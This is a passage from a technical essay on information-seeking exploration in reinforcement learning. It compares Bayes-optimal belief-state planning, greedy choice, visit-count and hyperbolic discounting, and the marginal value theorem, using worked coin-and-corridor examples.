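For an agent that learns by counting, the predicted gain has an exact formula. Let $n_s$ be the number of times an action has led to outcome $s$, including the imagined observations in the prior, and let $n$ be the total. With whole-number counts, the formula that Sun and colleagues use becomes

$$\bar g = \ln n - H_n - \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\left(\ln n_s - H_{n_s}\right)$$

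where $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$. The uniform coin starts with one imagined head and one imagined tail, so its first flip is worth ln 2 − 3/2 + 1 = 0.193 nats. After one real head the counts are 2 and 1, and the formula gives 0.137. After a head and a tail they are 2 and 2, and it gives 0.110.

The same counts always give the same gain, however the agent arrived at them, so the reward table never changes if the state consists of the agent's position and its counts. The counts also determine the probability of each next state. For example, with counts of 2 and 1, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to moving to 3 and 1, and probability 1/3 to moving to 2 and 2. Rewards and transitions now depend only on the current state and action, so the Bellman equation holds again.

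*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* calls a policy Bayes-optimal if it is the best one on this larger state space. The term comes from work on agents that seek an external reward. A Bayes-optimal agent needs no separate bonus for exploring, because its planning already counts the extra reward that better knowledge will bring. It still generally gets less reward than an agent that knew the world from the start, because it has to use some actions to learn.

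### Why expected gains can be added

The Bellman equation adds up rewards, so the planner needs to know that information gains can be added. Call the agent's belief about $\theta$ now $p_0$, its belief after one observation $p_1$, and its belief after two $p_2$. The distance from the first belief to the last splits into two parts:

$$\int p_2 \ln\frac{p_2}{p_0}\,d\theta = \int p_2 \ln\frac{p_2}{p_1}\,d\theta + \int p_2 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\,d\theta$$

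The first part is the gain from the second observation. The last integral would be the gain from the first observation if it were weighted by $p_1$ instead of $p_2$.

Averaging over the second observation removes the discrepancy. By Bayes' rule, $p_2(\theta) = p_1(\theta)\,p(o \mid \theta)/p(o)$. Multiplying by $p(o)$ and summing over all outcomes leaves $p_1(\theta)$, because the probabilities $p(o \mid \theta)$ sum to one. The agent's expected next belief therefore equals its current one. The last integral becomes the gain from the first observation, and the expected total is that gain plus the expected gain from the second.

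The coin shows how the errors cancel. Suppose the first flip has landed heads:

| Second flip | Probability | Sum of the two gains (nats) | Distance from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.265 | 0.432 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 0.458 | 0.125 |
| Average | | 0.330 | 0.330 |

The sum is wrong for both outcomes, too low for one and too high for the other, but the averages agree.

Sun and colleagues use this result to define the value of a belief $b$ with $\tau$ actions left:

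$$v_\tau(b) = \max_a\Big[\bar g_b(a) + \sum_o p_b(o \mid a)\, v_{\tau-1}(b')\Big]$$

where $v_0 = 0$ and $b'$ is the belief after taking action $a$ and seeing $o$. Working backwards shows that no policy can do better. With one action left, the best choice is the action with the largest predicted gain. If $v_{\tau-1}$ is the most that any policy could achieve from each possible next belief, then choosing the largest sum gives the most that any policy could achieve with one more action. The information the agent has already gained is a constant at that point, so a plan that maximises the remaining gain also maximises the expected total measured from the original prior.

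### Realised gains do not add up

Sun and colleagues warn that information gains, unlike ordinary rewards, cannot be meaningfully added up after the agent has received them. In one of their simulations, an agent draws 1,000 samples from three outcomes with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Its prior treats the outcomes as equally likely and has the weight of 50 observations. The sum of the one-step gains rises throughout, but the distance between the agent's current beliefs and its prior rises and falls, and the two values are far apart at the end.

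If the outcomes occur in exactly their expected proportions, the one-step gains sum to about 2.8 nats, whatever the order of the samples, but the final belief lies about 11 nats from the prior. This doesn't contradict the additivity result, which averages over the agent's prior, because that prior made probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 very implausible. A rule such as "stop after collecting three nats" would therefore stop an agent at a point with no clear meaning.

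*VIME* (2016), a paper on a method for exploration with neural networks, describes a common practice in reinforcement learning of adding the mutual information from each step to the reward, so that the learner maximises the total along its path. Summing the information gains is justified because, in expectation, they add up across steps, but this doesn't make the rewards stationary for a learner whose state leaves out its beliefs.

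### Two steps of the recursion

Suppose an agent has two flips left and one uniform coin. The recursion starts from the end:

1. With one flip left, the coin is worth 0.137 nats if the first flip landed heads, and the same if it landed tails.
2. With two flips left, the coin is worth 0.193 + ½ × 0.137 + ½ × 0.137 = 0.330 nats.

A fixed-reward planner would expect 0.386 nats, because it counts the first flip's gain twice.

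The agent can now also flip the coin that lands heads either 77% or 23% of the time. If it starts with the uniform coin, it does best to switch, as before. It also does best to switch if it starts with the other coin, because a second flip of that coin is worth only 0.111 nats. Both orders are worth 0.347 nats, and the recursion shows, before the agent has flipped anything, that one flip of each coin is best.

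### Sharing work between histories

The time needed to evaluate every sequence of actions and outcomes grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. With two actions and two outcomes per step, planning 45 steps ahead would mean evaluating 4⁴⁵ sequences, or about 10²⁷.

Much of this work is repetition, because different sequences often lead to the same counts. In the example with two coins and a ten-step corridor, the agent's position and its counts of heads and tails determine all that matters for the future. Over 45 steps, there are fewer than 100,000 combinations of position and counts, which a computer can work through easily.

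The planner can simplify further by ignoring the outcomes, tracking only how often it would flip each coin, and using the average gain for each flip. For 40 steps, this gives the even split of 15 flips each and its total of 2.04 nats. The forecast is correct for any plan that fixes the number of flips in advance, and an agent that adjusts the plan to the outcomes can only do better on average. For the uniform coin, adjusting helps little because the outcomes change the later gains only slightly. This method may be the simplest version of what Little and Sommer meant by estimating the decline directly.

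Exact planning is also practical if one number can represent the whole belief. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) models a forager that must infer which of two hidden states its environment is in. At each step the forager either collects another observation or commits to a decision, after which the environment may change. Its belief is the probability of one of the states, so dynamic programming can find the best rule for a forager that seeks reward and for one that seeks information.

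Neither shortcut works in the maze. The agent doesn't know where its moves lead, so it can't fix the number of visits in advance, and it keeps counts for 144 transition distributions. If any move could lead to any of the 36 rooms, there are about 4 × 10²¹ sequences of ten steps. Merging sequences with the same counts doesn't reduce this number much, because a short path seldom produces the same transitions in a different order.

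### Looking a limited number of steps ahead

A planner can run the recursion for $\tau$ steps, take the first action and then plan again. Under Sun and colleagues' limit, a shortened plan can miss at most $g\gamma^\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $g$ is the largest current gain. If the best action leads the next best by more than this limit, looking further ahead cannot change the choice.

The guarantee often requires looking many steps ahead. In the ten-step corridor with a γ of 0.95, the limit after eleven steps is 2.2 nats, which is twice the value of the best plan and therefore too large to rule anything out. After 45 steps, the limit is 0.38 nats. At that depth, flipping coin A scores about 0.5 nats higher than leaving for B. This lead exceeds the limit, which guarantees that flipping is right.

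Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, give stronger guarantees for problems where information matters only for a final decision. In their model, a searcher tracks a target that moves at random among $k$ places. The searcher checks one place a day and learns only whether the target is there. On the last day, the searcher makes a choice that earns a payoff between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a correct guess. The searcher's belief assigns a probability to each place, and the searcher can plan with a Bellman equation over these beliefs.

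Suppose the searcher's initial probabilities match the target's long-run distribution. Shaiderman and Solan prove that an extra day of searching then never lowers the value, and that a search of $n$ days comes within

$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n-1}$$

of the best that any number of days could achieve. The proof uses a deliberately simple strategy. A searcher who checks places at random finds the target with probability $1/k$ each day, knows its exact position at that moment, and can plan optimally from there. With four places and eleven days, the searcher is at most 0.056 short of the limit. This bound falls by a constant fraction, as a discount factor does, whereas the gain from the uniform coin falls as $1/(2n)$.

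They also prove that if a search of $n+1$ days is worth no more than one of $n$ days, then any longer search is also worth no more than one of $n$ days. In one example with four places, the chance of guessing correctly is 0.489 after two days of searching and 0.500 after either three or four, so three days are enough. In another, the target walks at random around a circle of four places, and the value of searching keeps rising towards one half without reaching it.

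The results depend on the starting belief. In an example with two places and different initial probabilities, the chance of a correct guess falls from 0.667 with one day to 0.611 with two and 0.602 with three. Each extra day provides another observation but also gives the target another day to move.

### Simulating what the agent would learn

A planner can also sample futures instead of listing them. In Bayes-adaptive planning, it can draw a possible world from the agent's current belief and simulate a run in it, updating a copy of the belief after each outcome. For the coin, the planner draws a bias $\theta$ from the prior, simulates flips with that bias and counts the heads and tails.

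The simulated outcomes have the right probabilities, even though $\theta$ stays the same throughout each run. Averaged over the uniform prior, the chance of two heads is $\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta = 1/3$. Updating the belief step by step gives ½ × 2/3, which is also 1/3.

Unlike fixed-reward planning, this method updates the imagined counts after each simulated step, so a second simulated flip yields 0.137 nats instead of 0.193. A ten-step run in the maze takes only ten such updates.

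For a fixed policy, the average over many simulated runs converges on the exact value, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. Finding the best policy is harder. A tree search can direct its simulations towards promising actions, and with suitable rules it converges on the exact answer as the number of runs grows without limit. It may still be inaccurate after the few thousand runs a planner might have time for. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, most planners that aim for the Bayes-optimal policy rely on heuristics or approximations because the exact problem is too complex.

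### When it is enough to choose greedily

Always choosing the largest immediate predicted gain works well if information is submodular, meaning that each observation adds less the more the agent has already observed.

Information about $\theta$ is submodular if the observations are independent once $\theta$ is known, as coin flips are. The expected gain from an observation $X$ after a set of observations $S$ is the entropy of $X$ given $S$ minus the entropy of $X$ given $\theta$. Adding observations to $S$ can't increase the first entropy on average and doesn't change the second, so the expected gain can't increase.

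Submodularity guarantees a greedy agent about 63% of the best possible total if it can choose any $k$ observations from a list. The argument is short:

1. Suppose the best $k$ observations are worth $I^*$ and the agent has gained $G$ so far. Adding all $k$ of the best observations to what it has would bring the total to at least $I^*$.
2. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least the gain from adding them together, so at least one of them is worth $(I^*-G)/k$ now.
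3. The greedy choice is worth at least as much, so each choice removes at least $1/k$ of the remaining shortfall.
4. After $k$ choices, the shortfall is at most $(1-1/k)^k I^*$, which is less than $I^*/e$, or 37% of the best total.

This guarantee covers an agent that chooses all its observations in advance, based on their expected gains. The proof extends to an agent that reacts to each outcome only if the gains fall after every outcome, not just on average. The uniform coin slightly violates this condition because its predicted gain rises after a tail that follows a hundred heads.

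For many questions, information gain isn't submodular. Suppose two hidden switches are each up or down with equal probability, and the agent wants to know only whether they match. Looking at one switch gives no information about the answer, but looking at both gives 0.693 nats. A greedy agent would therefore choose another observation that gives 0.01 nats over looking at either switch. Looking two steps ahead solves this problem. If the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are up, the agent must look ten steps ahead, because the first nine observations reveal nothing about the answer.

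In Little and Sommer's maze, the agent tries to learn every transition distribution, and the outcomes are independent once those distributions are known. The obstacle to greedy choice is that the agent must travel to make its observations. The 63% guarantee assumes that the agent can make any observation next, but in a maze its current choice determines which observations it can reach later.

In the corridor, a greedy agent never leaves coin A, because another flip always has some value and walking has none. Over 40 steps it gains 1.46 nats, against 2.04 for the even split. If thirty fresh coins lay side by side at the far end, an agent that walked there and flipped each one once would gain 5.79 nats, but the greedy agent would still gain only 1.46. With enough coins and time, the greedy agent's share of the best possible gain becomes as small as we like, so greedy choice can't guarantee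 any fixed percentage of that gain when the agent has to travel.

### Training a policy on the total gain

Statisticians who plan a sequence of experiments can do most of the computation before the first one. They train a neural network that takes the experiments and results so far and returns the next experiment. One way to train it is to repeat these steps:

1. Draw a value $\theta_0$ from the prior and let the network run a whole sequence of simulated experiments on it, which produces a history $h$.
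2. Draw $L$ more values, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_L$, from the same prior.
3. Score the history by how much better $\theta_0$ predicts it than the average of all the draws:

$$\ln\frac{p(h \mid \theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} p(h \mid \theta_l)}$$

4. Adjust the network to raise the average score.

On average, this score never exceeds the true information gain from the whole sequence. Because the score covers the whole sequence, the network can learn to choose an early experiment that becomes useful only later. Once trained, the network chooses each experiment almost immediately. However, training may not find the best policy, and if the prior is wrong, the network will have trained on unrepresentative cases.

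The score also has an upper limit. The average in the denominator includes $\theta_0$, so the ratio can't exceed $L+1$ and the score can't exceed $\ln(L+1)$, which is about 6.9 nats with 1,000 extra draws. In the maze, with a uniform prior, trying each of the 144 room-action pairs once yields about 59 nats of information in total. Raising the limit that high would take more than 10²⁵ draws.

An agent that learns by counting can avoid the ceiling by adding up the information gains it predicts from its imagined counts at each step of a simulated run. The average of these sums over many runs estimates the true total, because the gains are additive in expectation.

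### Adding visit counts to a learner's state

Most reinforcement learning agents don't compute their beliefs exactly, but they may still keep the statistics that determine their exploration bonus. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give those statistics to the agent as part of its state, an approach they call SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration). For a bonus based on visit counts, they add a map of those counts. The bonus stays the same, and a neural network learns how to use the map.

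The drawback is a much larger state space. If the agent never resets its counts, it never sees the same combination of position and counts twice, so it has to generalise from similar ones. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect neural networks to be better at this than at following a changing reward.

They tested the idea in several kinds of environment:

- In three 32 × 32 mazes without an external reward, agents that saw their counts generally visited more of the maze than agents with the same bonus but no counts. The same was true on a large three-dimensional map with lava, water and jump pads.
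- In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, agents without a bonus never earned a reward. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible result, but only when they saw the counts.
- In two sets of randomly generated levels that the agent saw as images, a matrix summarising earlier observations replaced the counts. In the harder set, the agents reached the goal consistently only with this addition.

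One of the successful algorithms in the 75-action maze had a memory and could in principle have learned to count its own visits, but it still did better when it received the counts directly. In another test, Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave trained agents a false map on which every location but one appeared visited, and the agents headed for that location. The agents had evidently learned to use the map to find places still worth visiting.

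The exact numbers come from DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner and loses a small amount for every move to the right. On a 30 × 30 grid, an agent choosing at random reaches the corner roughly once in a billion episodes. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and another to collect reward. The table gives the average return at each grid size for SOFE with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and for the best of three DeRL variants at that size.

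| Grid size | SOFE with DQN | Best DeRL variant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

SOFE with DQN did much better on the grids of size 20 and 30, but the difference at size 24 was far smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.26. The advantage also depended on the learning algorithm. With A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, SOFE scored no more than 0.13 on any of the three largest grids. At size 24, DeRL with PPO scored 0.63, while SOFE with PPO scored 0.07.

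The mazes are better evidence than DeepSea that the counts themselves help, because the maze agents differed only in whether they were given the counts, while DeRL differs from SOFE in other ways too. None of these tests compares SOFE with a planner that computes its future gains. SOFE gives the agent a record of what it has already visited, but the agent still has to learn from experience how its bonuses will fall.

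*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) also finds that memory is essential, in agents that receive no exploration bonus. The agents learned to explore just by maximising reward, provided that the environment had reusable structure and that they could remember what they had seen. The effect disappeared when either condition was missing.

### A claim that dynamic programming is already optimal

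In *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2019) claim to prove that dynamic programming is an optimal way to maximise the value of information. They define that value broadly, as any measure of how far an observation changes the agent's memory that satisfies five axioms, and use KL divergence in their simulations. They conclude that a simple greedy policy is optimal, which would make most of the methods above unnecessary.

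Whether dynamic programming works depends on whether memory is part of the state. In the 2019 version it partly is. The value function depends on the memory $M$, but the policy depends only on what the agent currently observes in the environment, so it can't act differently in the same place after learning more. The printed recursion also differs from the Bellman equation. If $F(M,a)$ is the information gained by taking action $a$ with memory $M$, the Bellman equation would be

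$$V(M) = \max_a\big[F(M,a) + V(M')\big]$$

where $M'$ is the updated memory. Peterson and Verstynen have the next step's gain, $F(M',a)$, where the equation needs the value of the whole remaining future, $V(M')$. Their version looks only one step ahead.

In a later version, *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2022) drop memory from the value function and use only the state of the environment. They acknowledge that memory "has path dependence and so violates the Markov property", and propose to solve this with a function that exactly undoes the last observation.

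The value of an observation depends on the agent's memory even if the agent can undo observations. With a single coin, the environment has only one state. The value of a flip depends on how many the agent has already made, but a value function of the environment's state must assign every flip the same value. The agent could undo its last flip and recover its earlier belief, but it would still need its current belief to know what the next flip is worth.

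The greedy policy fails in the corridor, where it stays at coin A. Peterson and Verstynen can make an agent stop by setting a "boredom" threshold, below which it ignores further information. With a threshold of 0.03 nats, the agent would stop flipping A after about 14 flips, which happens to suit a ten-step corridor and 40 steps in total. Other corridors would need other thresholds, just as they need other discount factors. Peterson and Verstynen say they can't yet derive the best threshold for a given environment.

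Their simulations don't test the claim about planning. In the one task that measures only information, an agent can choose any of four sources at every step, so it has no travel to plan. The greedy agent learned more in less time on this task than a slightly random version of itself. Their foraging task does involve travel, but it measures the reward the agents collected.

*A Path-Dependent Variational Framework for Incremental Information Gathering* (2020) concludes the opposite, that dynamic programming doesn't work for gathering information along a path. Dynamic programming requires that, from any point on an optimal path, the rest of the path is also optimal. The paper finds that this generally fails when the problem is restarted halfway along an optimal path, keeping only the current position and the destination.

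The restarted problem leaves out what the traveller has already learned. Two travellers at the same point with different knowledge should usually continue along different paths, so position alone isn't a sufficient state for dynamic programming. Adding knowledge to the state would fix this, but in this model knowledge is an amount learned about every point in space, so the state would have to include a whole function, which a planner could store only approximately.

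## Would another kind of discounting do better?

An ordinary discount factor reduces rewards according to how many steps away they are, but the information left to gain from a coin depends on how often it has been sampled. Discounting by the number of visits fixes this mismatch and can make the agent leave coin A at the right time, provided that someone has already worked out how quickly coins lose value. The foraging theorem that Little and Sommer suggested can be applied without knowing exactly how a coin's value declines, as long as there is a steady supply of fresh sources.

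### A discount for each visit

Moskovitz and colleagues study rewards that shrink by a constant factor with each visit. If a state is worth $r(s)$ at first and the agent has already visited it $n$ times, the next visit earns

$$\lambda^{n}\, r(s)$$

where $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1. The usual γ still discounts delay. With every step, γ reduces the value of every later reward, whereas λ reduces only the reward of the state that the agent visits.

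For the sources that lose 10% per sample, λ is 0.9. With γ left at 0.95, the planner values each source correctly. A source at the end of a twenty-step corridor keeps 36% of its value, as it should, because λ doesn't apply to walking.

Each source can have its own λ. In 1-2-3 Worlds, one try of action 1 reveals everything about it, so its λ is zero. γ can stay at 0.95 for planning routes. For action 2, the chance that the second target is still unseen halves with each try after the first, so from then on the average gain falls with a λ of one half.

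### Why a table of values is not enough

The ordinary Bellman equation fails with diminishing rewards, because the agent also has to know where the value of the next state comes from.

Suppose an agent has three steps, γ is 0.9, and room A earns 1 on the first visit and half as much on the second. The agent starts in A and then enters a corridor that earns nothing. In one world the corridor leads to a new room that earns 1, and in another it leads back to A. An agent starting in the corridor would value it at 0.9 in both worlds. For the agent that starts in A, the correct total is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 in the first world, but 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.405 in the second, because it has already used up half of A's reward. The current reward (1) and the next state's value (0.9) are the same in both worlds, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can give both totals. Moskovitz and colleagues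 prove this for any world with more than one state.

Their solution is a larger table, the λ representation. For a given policy, the entry $\Phi(s,s')$ is the discounted number of visits that an agent starting in $s$ will make to $s'$, with each repeat visit counting λ times as much as the one before. If $s_1$ is the next state, then

$$\Phi(s,s') = \begin{cases} 1 + \gamma\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[\Phi(s_1,s')] & \text{if } s = s' \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[\Phi(s_1,s')] & \text{if } s \neq s' \end{cases}$$

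If the agent is currently in $s'$, that counts as one visit, and the weight of every later visit to $s'$ is multiplied by λ. The value of a state $s$ is the sum of $\Phi(s,s')\,r(s')$ over all $s'$. Repeated sweeps of this recursion converge for the same reason that value iteration does.

With λ = 1, the table counts every visit in full, and reinforcement learning researchers call it the successor representation. With λ = 0, it counts only the first visit. In Little and Sommer's maze, a table for all pairs of room-action combinations would have 144 × 144 = 20,736 entries, far fewer than the number of possible beliefs.

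### What happens when the agent uses the wrong λ

The λ representation accounts for future visits but not past ones, so the agent needs the current rewards at every step, just as the fixed-reward planner needs to recompute its information gains. If the agent has those rewards, λ might seem to no longer matter.

Moskovitz and colleagues show that another kind of discounting does better in a small example. An agent starts between two states, with γ = 0.99. The left state earns 10 once and then nothing, while the right state earns 6 on every visit. An agent that assumes both rewards will last goes left, collects 10, finds the reward gone and spends the next step walking back. An agent with the correct λ for each state goes right and collects 6 + 0.99 × 6 = 11.94 over the same two steps. The agent that went left knew the correct current rewards at each step, so its error came from the fixed-reward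 approximation.

They made the same comparison in an experiment with four connected rooms. Three places gave rewards of 5, 10 and 5 on the first visit, and each reward halved with every visit. The agents combined four ready-made policies, one for reaching each room, and were always given the current rewards. Over 50 episodes of at most 40 steps, agents with the correct λ of 0.5 collected more than agents with λ = 0 or λ = 1. The result held when a fifth of the moves went in a random direction, and when the agents saw only images of the rooms. In a separate task with two rooms, a version of Q-learning also did best with the correct λ, although that test had only three runs per setting.

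An agent with λ = 1 that receives updated rewards is a fixed-reward planner that replans at every step. The four-room experiment therefore measures the loss from this kind of planning, which no experiment on information gain has isolated. In the four-room experiment, however, the reward really does fall by a constant factor, and the agents can only choose among a few policies.

In sample runs, the agents whose λ was too high stayed too long at rewarding places, whereas in the corridor a planner that ignores diminishing returns leaves too soon. Ignoring the decline makes an agent overvalue both the current source and those further away, so whether it stays too long or leaves too soon depends on the layout and the available plans.

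### A constant factor and the information curve

The uniform coin's gains don't fall by a constant factor, so no single λ fits them exactly. But the agent may not need an exact fit to make good choices.

Consider again the corridor of $L$ steps, with γ = 0.95. The planner recomputes A's current gain $g_A$ after each flip and uses λ to forecast later gains. It values a fresh coin at 0.193/(1 − γλ). One more flip of A delays the reward from B by a step, which costs a fraction 1 − γ of B's value, so the agent keeps flipping as long as

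$$g_A > (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{L}\,\frac{0.193}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, this is the fixed-reward planner's old rule. The table shows results for a ten-step corridor and 40 steps in total, calculated from the average gains.

| What λ matches | λ | Flips of A before leaving | Information in 40 steps (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decline | 1 | 2 | 1.63 |
| The hundred-and-first flip against the hundredth | 0.99 | 3 | 1.72 |
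| The discounted value of a fresh coin | 0.845 | 15 | 2.04 |
| The second flip against the first | 0.707 | 26 | 1.79 |

With a λ of 0.845, the agent leaves exactly when a belief-state planner would. The same λ works for every corridor, because the length affects only the power of γ. That is a real advantage over tuning γ, which needed a different value for each length. (With a twenty-step corridor, both planners stay for about 26 flips. This is too long for an agent that has only 40 steps, but the cause is the heavy discounting of delay, not the forecast of A's decline.)

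The value 0.845 is hard to find because calculating it requires the discounted sum of all the coin's future gains, which is the direct forecast that discounting was supposed to replace. Some of Moskovitz and colleagues' agents learn λ by comparing the rewards from consecutive steps in the same state. On a coin, that method would give about 0.71 after two flips and values close to 1 later, and either estimate leads to a poor choice in the corridor.

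Using the coin's true curve instead of a constant factor would break the recursion. The recursion works because one more visit multiplies the later rewards by the same λ, however many visits came before. Moskovitz and colleagues run into this problem with a reward that lasts for exactly $N$ visits. There, the table for $N$ visits requires the table for $N-1$, which requires the one for $N-2$, and so on down to one.

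A cheaper approach is to add up a few constant factors. For the first thirty flips of the uniform coin, the expression

$$0.129 \times 0.6^{\,n-1} + 0.064 \times 0.95^{\,n-1}$$

stays within about 8% of the expected gain from the $n$th flip. A planner could compute one table with λ = 0.6 and another with λ = 0.95, and add the two values. It would still have to keep count of its flips, to know how much of each part was left. This is a calculation for one coin and nobody has shown that it works in a maze, where the agent also has to learn where its actions lead.

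Moskovitz and colleagues consider it a limitation that their rewards recover only when a new episode begins, since food grows back and their agents would eventually consume everything. For information about an unchanging world, this assumption is accurate. If the world changed, old knowledge would go out of date and sources would become informative again. Moskovitz and colleagues sketch several rules for rewards that recover, but the one based on the time since the last visit has no recursion of this kind.

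### A discount that depends on the action

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis starts from seven axioms about rational planning and arrives at a value function in which the discount can differ between states and actions:

$$V(s) = r(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(s_1)]$$

The discount Γ can even exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the distant future eventually counts for nothing.

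The extra freedom allows preferences that a fixed γ can't represent. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down one level at a time. Staying for ever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row to the low path is worth 70, or 60 if the agent waits one step first. With γ = 0.9, a step on the high path must then earn 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there for ever would be worth −30 instead of 50. The middle path would be worth −20, which reverses the order of the two. If a step on the high path instead earns 25 with a discount of 0.5, the values of 60 and 50 are both correct, because 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

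With the two coins, the agent still leaves A after two flips if we discount every move at 0.95 and every flip at 0.80, even though walking is then discounted only for the delay and a fresh coin gets its correct value of 0.98 nats. The agent compares $g_A/(1-0.80)$ for staying with $0.95^{10} \times 0.193/(1-0.80)$ for leaving, and the factor $1/(1-0.80)$ cancels. The discount on a flip of A applies to everything that comes afterwards, so flipping A wrongly reduces the value of B too. Under λ, a flip of A reduces only the value of later flips of A.

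Refitting each coin's discount after every flip helps somewhat. The agent then leaves after about five flips and gains about 1.8 nats in 40 steps. But the refitted discount depends on what the agent has learned, which the state in this recursion doesn't include. Pitis assumes that preferences don't depend on history, and adds the relevant history to the state where necessary to satisfy that assumption. Once the state includes the agent's beliefs, however, the predicted gains are stationary and the agent no longer needs a special discount.

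### A discount that depends on the size of the future

Jaśkiewicz, Matkowski and Nowak (2011), in *Persistently Optimal Policies in Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Generalized Discounting*, replace multiplication by γ with an increasing function δ. A sequence of rewards is then worth

$$U = r_0 + \delta\big(r_1 + \delta(r_2 + \dots)\big)$$

Ordinary discounting is the case $\delta(x) = \gamma x$. A curved function such as $\delta(x) = \ln(1+x)$ reduces large future values by a greater proportion than small ones. This might seem useful here, since the fixed-reward planner overestimates the largest values most.

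The curve makes the agent's choices depend on its past rewards rather than on what it has learned. With $\delta(x) = \ln(1+x)$, suppose the last step offers either a sure reward of 1 or a 40% chance of 9. If the reward just before was zero, the sure reward scores 0.53 and the gamble 0.48, so the agent takes the sure reward. If it was 5, the sure reward scores 1.90 and the gamble 1.92, so the agent gambles. Because of this dependence, Jaśkiewicz and colleagues don't expect an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. They prove that, under certain conditions, some policy is optimal after every possible history.

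A function of the rewards alone also can't account for whether they come from one source or several. With the gains held fixed, ten flips of one fresh coin and one flip each of ten fresh coins produce the same sequence of rewards, 0.193 nats repeated ten times. Any δ therefore gives them the same value, although the single coin will yield 0.85 nats in total and the ten coins will yield 1.93.

### Hyperbolic weights

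A hyperbolic discount gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$. This weight falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, much as the information gained per step does. With $k = 0.4$, the weights for the second, third, tenth and hundredth steps are 0.71, 0.56, 0.22 and 0.025. These nearly match the uniform coin's expected information gains, which are 0.71, 0.55, 0.22 and 0.025 as fractions of the first.

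A fixed-reward planner with these weights is therefore almost exactly right for an agent that only flips one fresh coin. It predicts 1.47 nats from 40 flips, and the true figure is 1.46. But it predicts only 0.60 nats from walking ten steps to coin B and flipping it thirty times, when the true figure is 1.33. This is because the weights fall over the ten steps in the corridor as much as they would over ten flips of B.

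The value of $k$ also has to change with experience. After $n$ flips, the best fit is roughly $k = 1/(n+2.5)$, which is 0.4 for a fresh coin and 0.057 after fifteen flips. An agent that used a separate $k$ for each coin, and measured $t$ in flips of that coin, could forecast its gains well, but it would have to keep counts that ordinary discounting doesn't require. An agent that uses hyperbolic weights on delay also may not keep to its own plans.

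### Leaving when the gain falls to the average

Little and Sommer's other suggestion came from the study of how animals feed. In *Optimal Foraging, the Marginal Value Theorem* (1976), Charnov considered a predator that feeds in patches of food. Each patch yields less the longer the predator stays, and travelling between patches takes time and yields nothing. According to the theorem, the predator should leave a patch when its rate of gain there has dropped to its average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

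For identical patches the reasoning is short. If $I(n)$ is the total gain from $n$ steps in a patch and $\tau$ is the travel time, the long-run average rate is

$$R(n) = \frac{I(n)}{n+\tau}$$

One more step in the patch adds its gain to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises the average if the gain is above the current average and lowers it if the gain is below. Since the gains keep falling, it is best to leave when the next one would be below the average.

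The rule has no discount factor. It relies on the assumptions that the predator wants the highest average rate over a long time, that the gain in a patch falls steadily, and that patches are so numerous that the predator never has to return to one it has depleted. The predator also has to know the average rate.

### Endless coins, ten steps apart

An endless row of uniform coins, with ten steps from each to the next, meets these assumptions. The agent's long-run rate depends on how many times it flips each coin:

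| Flips per coin | Information per coin (nats) | Steps per coin | Nats per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.330 | 12 | 0.02747 |
| 5 | 0.596 | 15 | 0.03972 |
| 8 | 0.766 | 18 | 0.04258 |
| 9 | 0.812 | 19 | 0.04274 |
| 10 | 0.854 | 20 | 0.04270 |
| 15 | 1.022 | 25 | 0.04088 |

Nine flips per coin are best, because the ninth yields 0.0458 nats on average, which is above the rate of 0.0427, and the tenth yields only 0.0418. The fixed-reward planner flips each coin twice and gains about a third less.

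The rule also adjusts to the distance between coins. If they are five steps apart, the agent should flip each one six times, gaining 0.060 nats per step. If they are twenty steps apart, it should flip each one fifteen times, gaining 0.029. The fixed-reward planner flips each coin once at five steps apart, gaining 0.032 nats per step, and five times at twenty, gaining 0.024.

The best rule that uses how each coin lands to decide when to leave it raises the rate only from 0.04274 to 0.04276 nats per step. It leaves after eight flips if all eight match. Otherwise, it makes a tenth flip if the first nine include at least three heads and three tails, and stops at nine if they don't.

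An agent can find the right rate by experience. Suppose it starts like the fixed-reward planner, with two flips per coin, and measures a rate of 0.0275. If it then stays at each coin until the next flip is worth less than that rate, it makes sixteen flips per coin and its rate rises to 0.0404. With 0.0404 as the new threshold, it makes ten flips per coin and its rate rises to 0.0427. The next adjustment brings it to nine flips, where it stays. The agent never has to forecast a coin's whole curve, because the average rate it has measured contains what it needs to know about the coins ahead. The fixed-reward planner never uses this information.

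### Where the foraging rule stops applying

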